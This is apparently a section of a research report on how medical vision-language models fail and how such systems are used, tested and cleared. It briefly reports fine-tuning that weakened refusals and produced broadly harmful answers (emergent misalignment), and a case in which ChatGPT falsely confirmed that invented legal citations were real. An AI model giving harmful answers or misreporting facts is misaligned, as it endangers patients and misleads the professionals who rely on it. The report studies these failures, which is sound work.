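Newer general models vary widely in how often they confuse left and right. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked six models to draw a box around structures such as the left kidney. GPT-5.5 put none of its 56 boxes on the wrong side, Gemini 2.5 Pro put 3 there, Qwen-VL-Max 8, Gemini 3 Flash 18, GLM-4V-Plus 41 and GPT-5.1 42. Random placement would produce about 28 errors, so the last two models probably took "left" to mean the left of the picture instead of the patient's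 left. A clear instruction might correct that mistake, but it would not help a model that was guessing.

Chen and colleagues did not rotate or flip their images, so GPT-5.5's result does not prove that newer models would pass Wolf and colleagues' test. Both sets of left-right results cover only general models. Medical fine-tuning could teach the standard convention for naming sides, but training on normally oriented scans might also make a model rely more on where organs usually are. Those positions would be wrong for patients whose organs are mirrored or whose anatomy has been changed by surgery or a tumour. Such patients are uncommon. Flipped images should also be uncommon in hospital systems that preserve a scan's orientation, but they are more likely when somebody uploads a screenshot.

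### Negated findings

Radiology reports often use phrases such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, tested whether CLIP-type models can match such phrases to X-rays. They wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions with nearly the same meaning, one using a negated finding and the other a positive description. For example, they replaced "No pneumonia is seen" with "Aerated alveoli are seen" (the lung's air sacs contain air). Two radiologists reviewed the pairs.

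All seven medical models did worse on the negated versions. The positive descriptions are not exact equivalents, since a lung can contain air and still have a small patch of pneumonia. But phrases like "aerated alveoli" are unusual in reports, which should have made the positive questions harder.

One likely reason is that CLIP-style training treats a caption as wrong for every image in the batch except its own. "No pneumothorax" is true of most chest X-rays, so the model may learn not to match the phrase with many images it correctly describes. Captions that say what is absent are also less common in general training data. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) found that models given ordinary CLIP-style fine-tuning on chest X-rays had difficulty distinguishing the presence of a disease from its absence. Making the model choose between positive and negative statements during training improved its results, including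 on X-rays from other sources.

Fine-tuning a model to fix one weakness can make it worse at other tasks. Vu (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, trained CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, to handle negated searches better, but its accuracy on positive searches fell slightly. Abbasi and colleagues tried to limit such damage by making larger changes to the layers that contributed most to handling negation. This improved results on negated statements without weakening the model's general ability to match images with text.

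This failure could occur every day in a hospital that searches for images using wording from reports. For classification, developers can try describing the normal category as "clear lungs" instead of "no pneumonia", but they still need to test whether this works.

### New hospitals, rare findings and patient groups

MedScope is the clearest example of a narrow model failing on patients from elsewhere. It found none of 48 pneumothoraxes on X-rays from an outside source. Gurram traced this to the first stage of training, which included only four images with the condition, and to a later stage that made the model less likely to report findings. After he added pneumothorax patients to every stage, the model found 53 of 100 cases in new patients. The main test could not reveal the failure or the repair, because the model's scores on it did not change.

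Pneumothorax was rare in MedScope's training, though the condition itself is not especially rare. A hospital can expect to see many diseases that were similarly rare in a model's training data. It would need to test sensitivity separately for each important finding, because an average across common diseases could hide a complete failure on another disease.

In Lotfinia and colleagues' swap test, every system that used the image on the first set of X-rays also used it on 1,380 questions from a second source. The type of X-ray sometimes mattered more than its source. Blacking out the marked area changed 72% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, but only 21% on those taken from front to back, which are mostly portable images of sicker patients. The two groups had different mixes of disease, so the difference may not be due to how the X-rays were taken.

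Sex made little difference in that study. The largest accuracy gap between women and men was 5.9 points, in a text-only model. MedGemma 1.5's use of the images did not differ significantly by sex, age or type of X-ray. Gemma-4-26B followed opposite-status swaps less often for older patients, changing 48% of its correct answers for those aged 70 or over and 61% for those under 50.

A model's confidence can be less well calibrated for some demographic groups than for others. In *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, Shen, Szeto and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini four worked examples and asked it to classify retina photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The table shows the difference in calibration error between groups, in percentage points, before and after the paper's correction.

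| Images | Women and men, before | Under 60 and 60 or over, before | Under 60 and 60 or over, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 4.8 | 19.4 | 9.5 |
| Skin | 5.0 | 30.3 | 3.1 |
| Chest X-ray | 4.9 | 23.3 | 1.6 |

The calibration gaps between age groups probably reflect differences in accuracy more than differences in confidence. On skin images, GPT-4o-mini was right 74.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 23.7%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98%. Average confidence could then differ by only 3 or 4 points between the two age groups, so most of the 30-point gap in calibration must come from a difference in accuracy.

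The correction involves prompting the model about each group without an image, then adjusting the probabilities so that both answers start at 50%. This worked in these tests, but 50% is a questionable starting point for diseases that become more common with age. Confidence matched accuracy more closely after the correction, but overall accuracy on skin images did not change. GPT-4o-mini had no medical fine-tuning here, so the experiment does not show whether such training would widen or narrow the gaps. Any hospital that treats both younger and older adults would face the condition tested here.

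### What narrow training can damage

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 medical questions, about three quarters from SLAKE and the rest from VQA-RAD, and compared it with the base model on skills outside the main training task. They then repeated the training with added requests to draw boxes around organs, using either shuffled or correct boxes. Scores for open questions count words that match the reference answer, and box overlap is measured from 0 to 1.

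| Training | SLAKE, open questions | SLAKE, closed questions | VQA-RAD, open questions | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 64.6% | 38.1% | 0.11 |
| Answers only | 80.0% | 77.1% | 29.0% | No boxes |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 80.3% | 79.7% | 29.7% | 0.02 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 83.0% | 78.4% | 29.0% | 0.39 |

After training on answers alone, the model did not draw a box for any of the 418 requests, replying instead with short phrases such as "Left Lung". The base model's boxes had been little better than a fixed box in the centre of every image, which scored 0.10, so training mostly removed the ability to follow the format. Training with shuffled boxes restored only the format. Including correct boxes in about 15% of the training examples also taught the model where to place them, and overlap was still 0.36 on images not seen in training.

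The fall in the VQA-RAD score is a different problem. Chen and colleagues attribute it to SLAKE's answer style. They describe VQA-RAD as outside the training mix, although 1,793 of the training examples came from it. This small share of examples in VQA-RAD's style evidently did not keep the score from falling. Some of the fall may be because short answers share fewer words with the reference.

This kind of damage is likely in practice because hospitals often want to train models on one narrow task. Even broad medical training can weaken other skills, as MedGemma's modest losses on general-knowledge tests show. Developers can check for both problems by testing the model on the same set of unrelated tasks before and after training.

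Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of unsafe requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found this in text models even when the training examples were harmless, although deliberately harmful examples weakened refusals more. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on ordinary questions and answers therefore has reason to repeat safety tests afterwards.

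In a more extreme experiment, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained text models on deliberately bad medical advice, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. A hospital is much less likely to train on such data, because ordinary medical collections contain mistakes but are not made up of harmful advice. Neither experiment used medical images, so the results may not carry over to VLMs trained on scans.

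### Would a confidence score reveal the error?

Some of these answers follow from measurements and others from how the failure works.

| Failure | Would confidence reveal it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or black image | Rarely | Average confidence stayed near 79% in Wu and colleagues' tests |
| Another patient's image | No | Average confidence was slightly higher than with the right image |
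| Invented finding | Partly | A stricter threshold removes false claims but can also remove true ones |
| Finding left out of a report | No | There is no statement for a score to describe |
| Left and right reversed | Probably not | A model using the wrong convention could be equally confident every time |
| Misread negation | No | In a CLIP-type model, the error is in the match score itself |
| Disease rarely seen in training | Probably not | The model may have learned to treat its signs as normal |
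| Unequal errors between patient groups | Only with separate checks for each group | An overall average can hide the difference |
| Lost skill or output format | Not reliably | Repeating the old tests would reveal it, and software can detect a missing box |
| Weaker refusals or broad misbehaviour | No | The score estimates whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe to give |

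## Studies of clinicians and lawyers who use these systems

When a hospital uses a VLM to draft X-ray reports, a radiologist normally checks and signs each one, so a wrong draft does harm mainly when the radiologist accepts it. In several studies, radiologists worked faster from drafts, and reviewers judged the finished reports to be as good as those written without drafts, or slightly better. Few of these studies checked whether individual errors in the drafts remained in the signed reports. In experiments where readers were shown wrong suggestions, they often accepted them, though most of these experiments used older kinds of software.

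### Drafted reports in hospitals

The largest comparison comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a VLM that the hospitals had trained on their own X-rays and reports. Its draft reports were ready within seconds in the dictation software that radiologists already used. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays read with a draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before they began using the model.

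Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, a reduction of 15.5%. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be between 8 and 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no similar change, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain it. But radiologists chose when to use the draft template rather than being assigned it at random, and they may have chosen it more often for straightforward X-rays.

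Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Corrections after signing were about as rare in the AI-assisted reports (17) as in the earlier ones (16). These counts are too small to rule out a correction rate anywhere from half to double the earlier one.

The radiologists edited the drafts rather than simply signing them. Their edits amounted to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other parts of the body. But a radiologist can rewrite the style of a draft and still leave a false finding in it, and comparing finished reports cannot show how often that happened.

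Northwestern has since used generative drafts for CT. Carey writes in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* that reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter in a study of 52,230 scans.

Huang and colleagues also searched the X-ray drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, without sending alerts to staff. The search found 24 of 33 cases. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the collapse small, suspected or uncertain, but the draft said there was no significant collapse. A radiologist who trusted those drafts would not have known that the image was doubtful.

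A Chinese trial found a shift towards certainty in the other direction. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a small general VLM from DeepSeek, on about 395,000 chest X-rays. Expert reviewers gave the fine-tuned model's unedited reports an average score of 3.22, compared with 1.57 for the base model's. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned model at three hospitals with 296 patients. For each patient, one junior radiologist worked from the model's draft and another wrote a report unaided, before a senior radiologist finalised the report for clinical use.

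Drafts cut the average time from 148 to 121 seconds and raised the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. The scores also varied less. Different people wrote the two sets of reports, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement.

The junior radiologists who had AI drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and those who didn't diagnosed it in 36.1%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made the radiologists more confident, so they might write "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis". Firmer wording is an improvement only if the patient has the disease. Both groups read the same X-rays, so they must have disagreed about at least 48 patients, and one group was wrong about each of them. Expert reviewers agreed slightly more with the AI-assisted reports overall, which is mild evidence in their favour. Only a CT scan or the patient's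 later course could establish who had pneumonia.

### Whether errors in a draft survive

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft reports for 20 chest CT scans, using the original reports. To measure how many errors radiologists catch, they also had it insert one to three known errors into half of the drafts. Three readers edited either these drafts or a standard template. The median time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the drafts.

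The 30 finished reports that began as drafts contained about 8 clinically significant errors, and the 29 that began as templates contained 11. That is encouraging, but by a rough calculation from the published averages, the drafts could still have added as many as 0.23 errors per report. The totals also combine planted errors that the readers left in with mistakes they made themselves. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

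The reporting software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. This would draw the reader's attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones.

*Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow* gives a more direct count of how often software errors affect clinicians' reports, although the software outlines tumours on PET/CT scans and is not a VLM. Nine readers assessed patients with lymphoma using outlines that sometimes included healthy areas or left out disease. These errors did not harm the report in 80 of 88 readings. Readers misinterpreted 5 of 44 false outlines. Trainees overlooked disease in 3 of the 15 readings where the software had left some out, while consultants caught every omission. An outline drawn on the scan may be easier to check than a sentence in a fluent report, so these rates may not apply to VLM drafts.

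Clinicians may also check drafts less carefully as they get used to a system. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes five radiologists who used a generative model to draft reports on 756 chest X-rays. By the end of the experiment, their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted unedited rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. If the drafts were equally good throughout, the radiologists had become more willing to accept them. The researchers say this did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

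Radiologists often disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists scored original and AI-generated reports. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. Of 369 corrections to the AI-generated reports, 295 came from only one of the three. Such disagreement makes real differences harder to detect. Huang and colleagues' review has the same problem, since its raters were unanimous about accuracy for only 61% of reports.

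### Speed and accuracy with older detection software

Studies of older detection software, which scores each finding on a fixed list, also report large savings in time. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested such software at a Singapore hospital, together with a tool that turned accepted findings into a report. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, and again with the software at least four weeks later. Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal.

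The study did not measure accuracy. The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases but added a finding in only 3.1%. Either the software missed very little or the readers seldom looked beyond its list, perhaps because twelve seconds left them little time to search for anything else.

Four commercial AI products did not improve radiologists' accuracy in a German study described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once unaided and once with each product. Three radiologists became faster and four became more confident. For fluid around the lung and for nodules, some radiologists were less accurate with some products than without them because of extra false alarms.

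### Wrong suggestions and experience

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

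The table compares this experiment with the PET/CT study and with *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers saw false alerts on brain scans. None of the three studies used a vision-language model.

| Images | What the researchers measured | Least experienced readers | Most experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 82.3%, then 45.5% |
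| Brain scans | Scans rated clear without the software, then with a false alert | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |
| PET/CT | Readings that overlooked disease the software had left out | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Experience helped in all three, but even experienced radiologists reading mammograms became much less accurate. Wrong suggestions were common in that experiment and came just after a run of correct ones, so its figures cannot be used to predict how often radiologists make mistakes in ordinary work.

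Less experienced readers can also gain a lot from good suggestions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback on X-rays raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6. At those rates, the feedback would improve students' accuracy on average if it was correct more than about 42% of the time. A hospital would still need to consider which patients the errors affected. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes an experiment with 35 bedside X-rays in which reports filled in by AI brought novices up to the accuracy of more experienced readers.

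Language models produce a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging reports with estimates of cancer risk. Advanced residents were far less likely than junior ones to follow a wrong estimate. The cases were synthetic and contained no images, so the experiment did not test whether residents could tell when a model had misread a scan.

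AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a 2026 experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases. GPT-4o was right in 27% of cases when given the images, while GPT-5 was right in 76% when given a radiologist's written description. Both the model and the input changed, so the gap does not measure the value of the description alone. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds that a reader would accept a wrong suggestion.

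In another experiment covered by AuntMinnie, 12 readers described 40 brain MRI scans and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. Its accuracy correlated closely with the quality of each reader's descriptions. Because the model worked from the descriptions, it could not identify an abnormality the reader had left out, although a VLM reading the scan might.

### Confident wording and displayed confidence

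A good explanation makes a suggestion more persuasive, whether or not the suggestion is right. In Song and colleagues' experiment, better explanations lowered the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion by 21% and raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a benign tumour as cancer but gave a good explanation, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

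Citations were even more strongly associated with acceptance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), where 46 physicians answered questions first without a language model and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

| What physicians did | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped a wrong answer for correct advice | 34% | 77% |
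| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways, such as plausibility, so the citation may not explain the whole difference. Still, physicians seemed more willing in general to follow the model's advice when it included a citation, but no better at choosing when to follow it.

The format of an explanation also affects accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked alone, and others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. GPT-4 received the images as well as the text, so this is one of the few such experiments on a VLM. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the radiologists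 were most accurate with the step-by-step argument, and that the ranked list raised the risk of following wrong advice.

This finding complicates efforts to show ambiguity by listing alternatives. A list can show a radiologist that the case is uncertain, but it also gives them four or five wrong answers they might accept. The lists in this experiment were not conformal prediction sets, so a hospital would need to test those separately.

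Displayed confidence scores have had modest effects so far, in studies of image classifiers rather than VLMs. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their own confidence at 7.82 when they saw that the classifier was confident and 7.69 when they saw that it was uncertain, a gap of 0.13. When clinicians could not see the classifier's certainty, the gap between cases where it was confident and cases where it was uncertain was 0.07, so the display may have added only about 0.06.

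In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells and saw an uncertainty score with each prediction. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study had no comparison without scores, so the scores may have prevented some errors. Some wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would have misled an expert who trusted the scores. Explaining the sources of uncertainty lowered the experts' confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but the reported improvement did not extend to those with low scores.

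Explanations do not reliably protect readers from a bad model's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased predictions from older software reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians may also like an explanation format that does not make them safer. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings to a marked area combined with a written report, but half of them trusted false diagnoses across the formats tested.

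People who read medical images with these systems can become overconfident too. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, software that looked for early tooth decay made readers more confident in both their right and their wrong answers. The gap between the two narrowed for students and general dentists, so their confidence became a poorer guide to their errors, while dental radiologists kept a clearer gap. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents reading mammograms changed their confidence but not their rating, it was mainly because they trusted the software over their own first judgement. A hospital that relies on junior doctors to ask for help when unsure could therefore get fewer requests even if the doctors make just as many errors.

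### Why incident reports miss errors

An incident report can establish that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported or how many times staff used the system without trouble. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives this warning about its own public database of device problems.

Errors in AI-drafted reports are especially likely to go unrecorded, because a false statement only survives into a signed report if the radiologist did not notice it. Somebody else then has to discover the mistake, trace it to the draft and decide to report it. If staff discover 20 of 100 such errors, trace 5 to the draft and report 1, the database will hold only 1 of the 100.

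Figures from ordinary radiology suggest how large the gap is between errors made and errors corrected. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), reviewers found an average of 0.15 errors per original, human-written report on abnormal X-rays from one collection. Before radiologists at Northwestern began using the model, they issued corrections to only 0.13% of reports. The hospitals and the mix of patients differed, and many of the errors the reviewers found may have been too small to need a correction, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain unless some errors that needed correction never got one.

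Which errors are discovered depends partly on chance. Huang and colleagues describe a patient whom an emergency department sent home after a human reader's preliminary report missed a large collapsed lung. A senior radiologist caught the mistake on a second reading of the X-ray, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. A hospital can make errors in drafts easier to trace by keeping every draft with the signed report, as Northwestern did, and having radiologists compare a random sample of drafts with the images.

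### How lawyers check machine output

All the experiments above involved clinicians, so they do not measure how often a patent attorney would accept a model's wrong account of a drawing. A surveyor or judge reading a site plan would face yet another task.

Court cases about invented citations give some evidence of how lawyers check text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and relied on its answer that they were, although searching a legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

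The case shows that a lawyer can mistake a model's stated confidence for verification, but not how common this mistake is. The airline's lawyers and the court discovered the problem when they looked for the cited decisions and could not find them. A wrong reference number in a patent description is harder to detect because somebody has to check the text against the drawing, and the error might go unnoticed until the patent is in dispute.

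The method used for PET/CT would work here with little change. Researchers could give patent attorneys draft descriptions containing known errors, such as the misplaced part numbers in PatentLMM's output, and count how many errors remained in the version the attorneys were ready to file.

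## How medical and legal deployments have been approved, tested and monitored

Regulators approve products for stated uses, so a company may be allowed to sell a model for one task but not another. Medical software that interprets images generally needs approval before sale, and each hospital then has to find out how well it works on its own patients. Most legal software that reads drawings needs no similar approval. Patent offices and courts mainly rely on the person who signs a document to check it, whatever software helped to write it.

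### Clearance in the United States

Most AI software for medical images reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety. A lower-risk product with no suitable predicate can go through De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new category of device. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by the consultancy Innolitics, lists 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in three months, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

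The FDA can clear a product as equivalent to one that looks for quite different diseases. The FDA (2025) cleared ChestView US, made by the French company Gleamer, to draw boxes around four kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue in which something has replaced the air), abnormalities of the pleural space around the lungs, and abnormalities of the mediastinum or hila (the centre of the chest and the roots of the lungs). The predicate, or earlier product used for comparison, was Aorta-CAD, which looks for calcium in the aorta and for a widened aorta. Gleamer argued that both products mark areas for a doctor to consider, so the change of disease was not a new intended use.

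Gleamer still had to show that ChestView itself worked. It ran the software alone on 3,884 cases and reported AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97. It also had radiologists and emergency physicians read 240 cases with and without the software, and both groups were more accurate with it.

ChestView gives users more control over scope than most models that write free text. It can report only four kinds of finding. When it finds none of them, it lists what it looked for, so users are less likely to assume that the whole X-ray is normal. If a file falls outside its approved use, it marks the image "OUT OF SCOPE" and gives the reason.

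The software draws a solid box when its confidence passes a high threshold and a dotted box when it passes only a lower one. The published summary gives no calibration figure for this confidence, but readers can roughly estimate how often each kind of box is right from the sensitivity and specificity reported at each threshold.

Among patients with nodules, 48.2% pass the high threshold and 82.9% pass the lower one, so 34.7% get only a dotted box. Among patients without nodules, 0.6% get a solid box and 3.8% get only a dotted one. If 100 of 1,000 patients have nodules, the software would produce about 35 correct dotted results and 34 false ones. The table repeats this calculation for all four abnormalities, assuming that either 10% or 2% of patients have each one.

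| Abnormality | Solid box right, 10% have it | Dotted box right, 10% have it | Solid box right, 2% have it | Dotted box right, 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 90% | 50% | 62% | 16% |
| Mediastinum or hila | 88% | 63% | 58% | 24% |
| Consolidation | 82% | 41% | 45% | 11% |
| Pleural space | 79% | 20% | 42% | 4% |

A doctor cannot tell from a dotted box's appearance whether it has a 63% or a 20% chance of being right. The pleural estimates for dotted boxes are the least certain, because the two thresholds give almost the same results there. Even so, the chance that a dotted box is right clearly varies by disease and clinic. A hospital could calculate that chance from the published figures and its own disease rates, or measure it by checking a sample of each kind of box.

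The FDA record for qXR-Detect, another chest X-ray product, also relies on AUC. Innolitics reproduces the acceptance criteria for the software's standalone performance, which its maker, Qure.ai, stated as AUC values. These two records show that a company can get clearance on measures of ranking and detection, though they don't establish that every FDA summary omits calibration. Such measures would stay the same if the software stated 99% confidence where 70% was justified.

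### Three products from 2026

DeepHealth, Aidoc and Harrison.ai announced FDA decisions in 2026 about software built on foundation models, which are broadly trained models that developers can adapt to several tasks. DeepHealth received clearance, while Aidoc and Harrison.ai received Breakthrough Device Designation, which does not permit a company to sell the product. Designation offers the company regular contact with the FDA, flexibility in trial design where appropriate, and priority when it applies for authorisation.

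| Product | FDA decision | Function | Position in the US when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Clearance, September | Detects and locates four categories of finding | Cleared as an aid to doctors |
| Aidoc First Read | Designation, June | Drafts text for chest X-ray reports | Investigational use only |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Designation, November | Drafts reports from current and earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports | Investigational use only |

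Chest XRay is built on a broad model, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists only four categories of finding in its clearance, the same four that ChestView covers. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI* notes that DeepHealth has bought Gleamer. The two products may therefore be closely related, but ChestView's accuracy figures may not apply to a newer model.

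The company says European customers already use the same model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. That is evidence of demand and technical reliability, but not of accuracy, because examinations are counted whether or not anyone checks the results. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the cleared use as adjunctive, meaning the software supports a doctor's reading of the X-ray. The clearance therefore does not show whether the same model could write a safe report.

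First Read drafts report text. Aidoc (2026) describes it as a broad tool for analysing chest X-rays, but a footnote limits the designation to four life-threatening findings. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for the drafts. Aidoc says First Read shares an architecture with the company's cleared software for flagging urgent abdominal CT scans. That clearance supports using the software to sort CT scans. Writing sentences about an X-ray is a different task, in which a model can also get the severity or side of a finding wrong.

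Harrison.ai has published more figures, all from the company itself. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. The company also tested its drafts for 14 important findings and says that, on average, they included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. If that holds in practice, drafts could prevent many errors, but the figure does not show how often a radiologist would accept those additions, how many findings the drafts invent, or how many abnormalities they omit that the radiologist would have caught alone.

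According to Harrison.ai, only 16% of devices with Breakthrough designation have received marketing authorisation, compared with two of its own four. A designated device can therefore be far from a product that hospitals can buy. The other 84% have not necessarily failed, because many may still be in development.

### Has the FDA cleared a model that drafts reports?

No vision-language model that drafts radiology reports from images appears to have received FDA clearance by early December 2026. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of the drafting tools then under development. Aidoc and Harrison.ai both describe their products as investigational in their announcements. a2z Radiology AI (2026) stated in December that its drafting product for CT was not cleared or commercially available in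 the US.

In March, the FDA reportedly granted Breakthrough status to a generative radiology model for the first time, choosing Cognita's chest X-ray system. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% improvement in reading efficiency, based on preliminary data. The FDA does not usually explain why a product qualified, even to its maker, so outsiders cannot tell which of these early results, if any, persuaded it.

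Unauthorised systems have already written the first drafts of some US patients' radiology reports. Palmer explains that radiology practices use these systems in studies approved by institutional review boards, the committees that oversee research on people. A board considers whether a study protects its participants, and its approval does not certify that the model is accurate enough for general sale.

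In August, DeepHealth received FDA clearance for breast ultrasound software that finds lesions, describes them with a standard set of categories and produces structured draft reports, according to HLTH's *DeepHealth Secures FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Automation* (2026). When software fills in a structured report from a few fixed choices, a regulator can test each choice much as it would test a detection tool. A model that writes free text is harder to test this way because it can make claims that no test covered.

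Drafts are hard to validate because they can make so many different claims. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every finding separately would not be feasible. Testers also have to check locations, measurements, severity and changes since the last scan. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, finds that they are generally weak at measuring abnormalities and locating them precisely, though the models vary considerably.

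False findings also add up when software checks a scan for many conditions. a2z Radiology AI gives 182 as the number of findings its drafting product covers. Suppose software checks for that many and wrongly reports each absent finding 1% of the time, a specificity of 99%, which would look excellent in a test for one disease. A normal scan would then produce 1.8 false findings on average. If the errors were independent, 84% of normal scans would have at least one false finding, and keeping 90% of normal scans free of them would require an average specificity of about 99.94% for each finding.

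### What happens when the maker retrains the model

Clearance applies to the version the maker tested. If retraining the model could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to submit a new 510(k). Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve specified future changes in advance, so the maker doesn't have to submit a new application for each one.

The plan has to describe the changes, how the maker will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, it might allow the maker to add X-rays from new scanners as long as sensitivity for each finding stays above a set level on a test collection that the developers never use for training. A plan to retrain a detection model would not normally let the maker turn the model into a report writer, because that would change what the product is for.

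Few products have such plans. Twelve of the 86 records in Innolitics' quarterly count mentioned one. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, puts the share at about 10% of new AI clearances for 2025. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*, reports that qXR-Detect has a plan. The FDA's public database has a field for this, so a hospital can check before buying. The FDA (2024) entry for Saige-Dx, DeepHealth's breast-cancer software, has "No" in that field.

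The choice of test matters more for a retrained model than for a new one. Suppose a product draws a solid box when confidence reaches 80%, and retraining raises all its scores without changing their order. AUC would stay the same, but cases that used to score 75% might now score 85% and get a solid box, so doctors would see more false alarms marked as reliable. A plan that required only a stable AUC would allow this update. Testing sensitivity and specificity at the displayed thresholds would reveal the problem.

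A plan for a medical VLM would also need to set minimum results for each important finding, to catch failures like MedScope's on collapsed lungs. If users will see or act on the confidence scores, the plan would need to set minimum results for those too.

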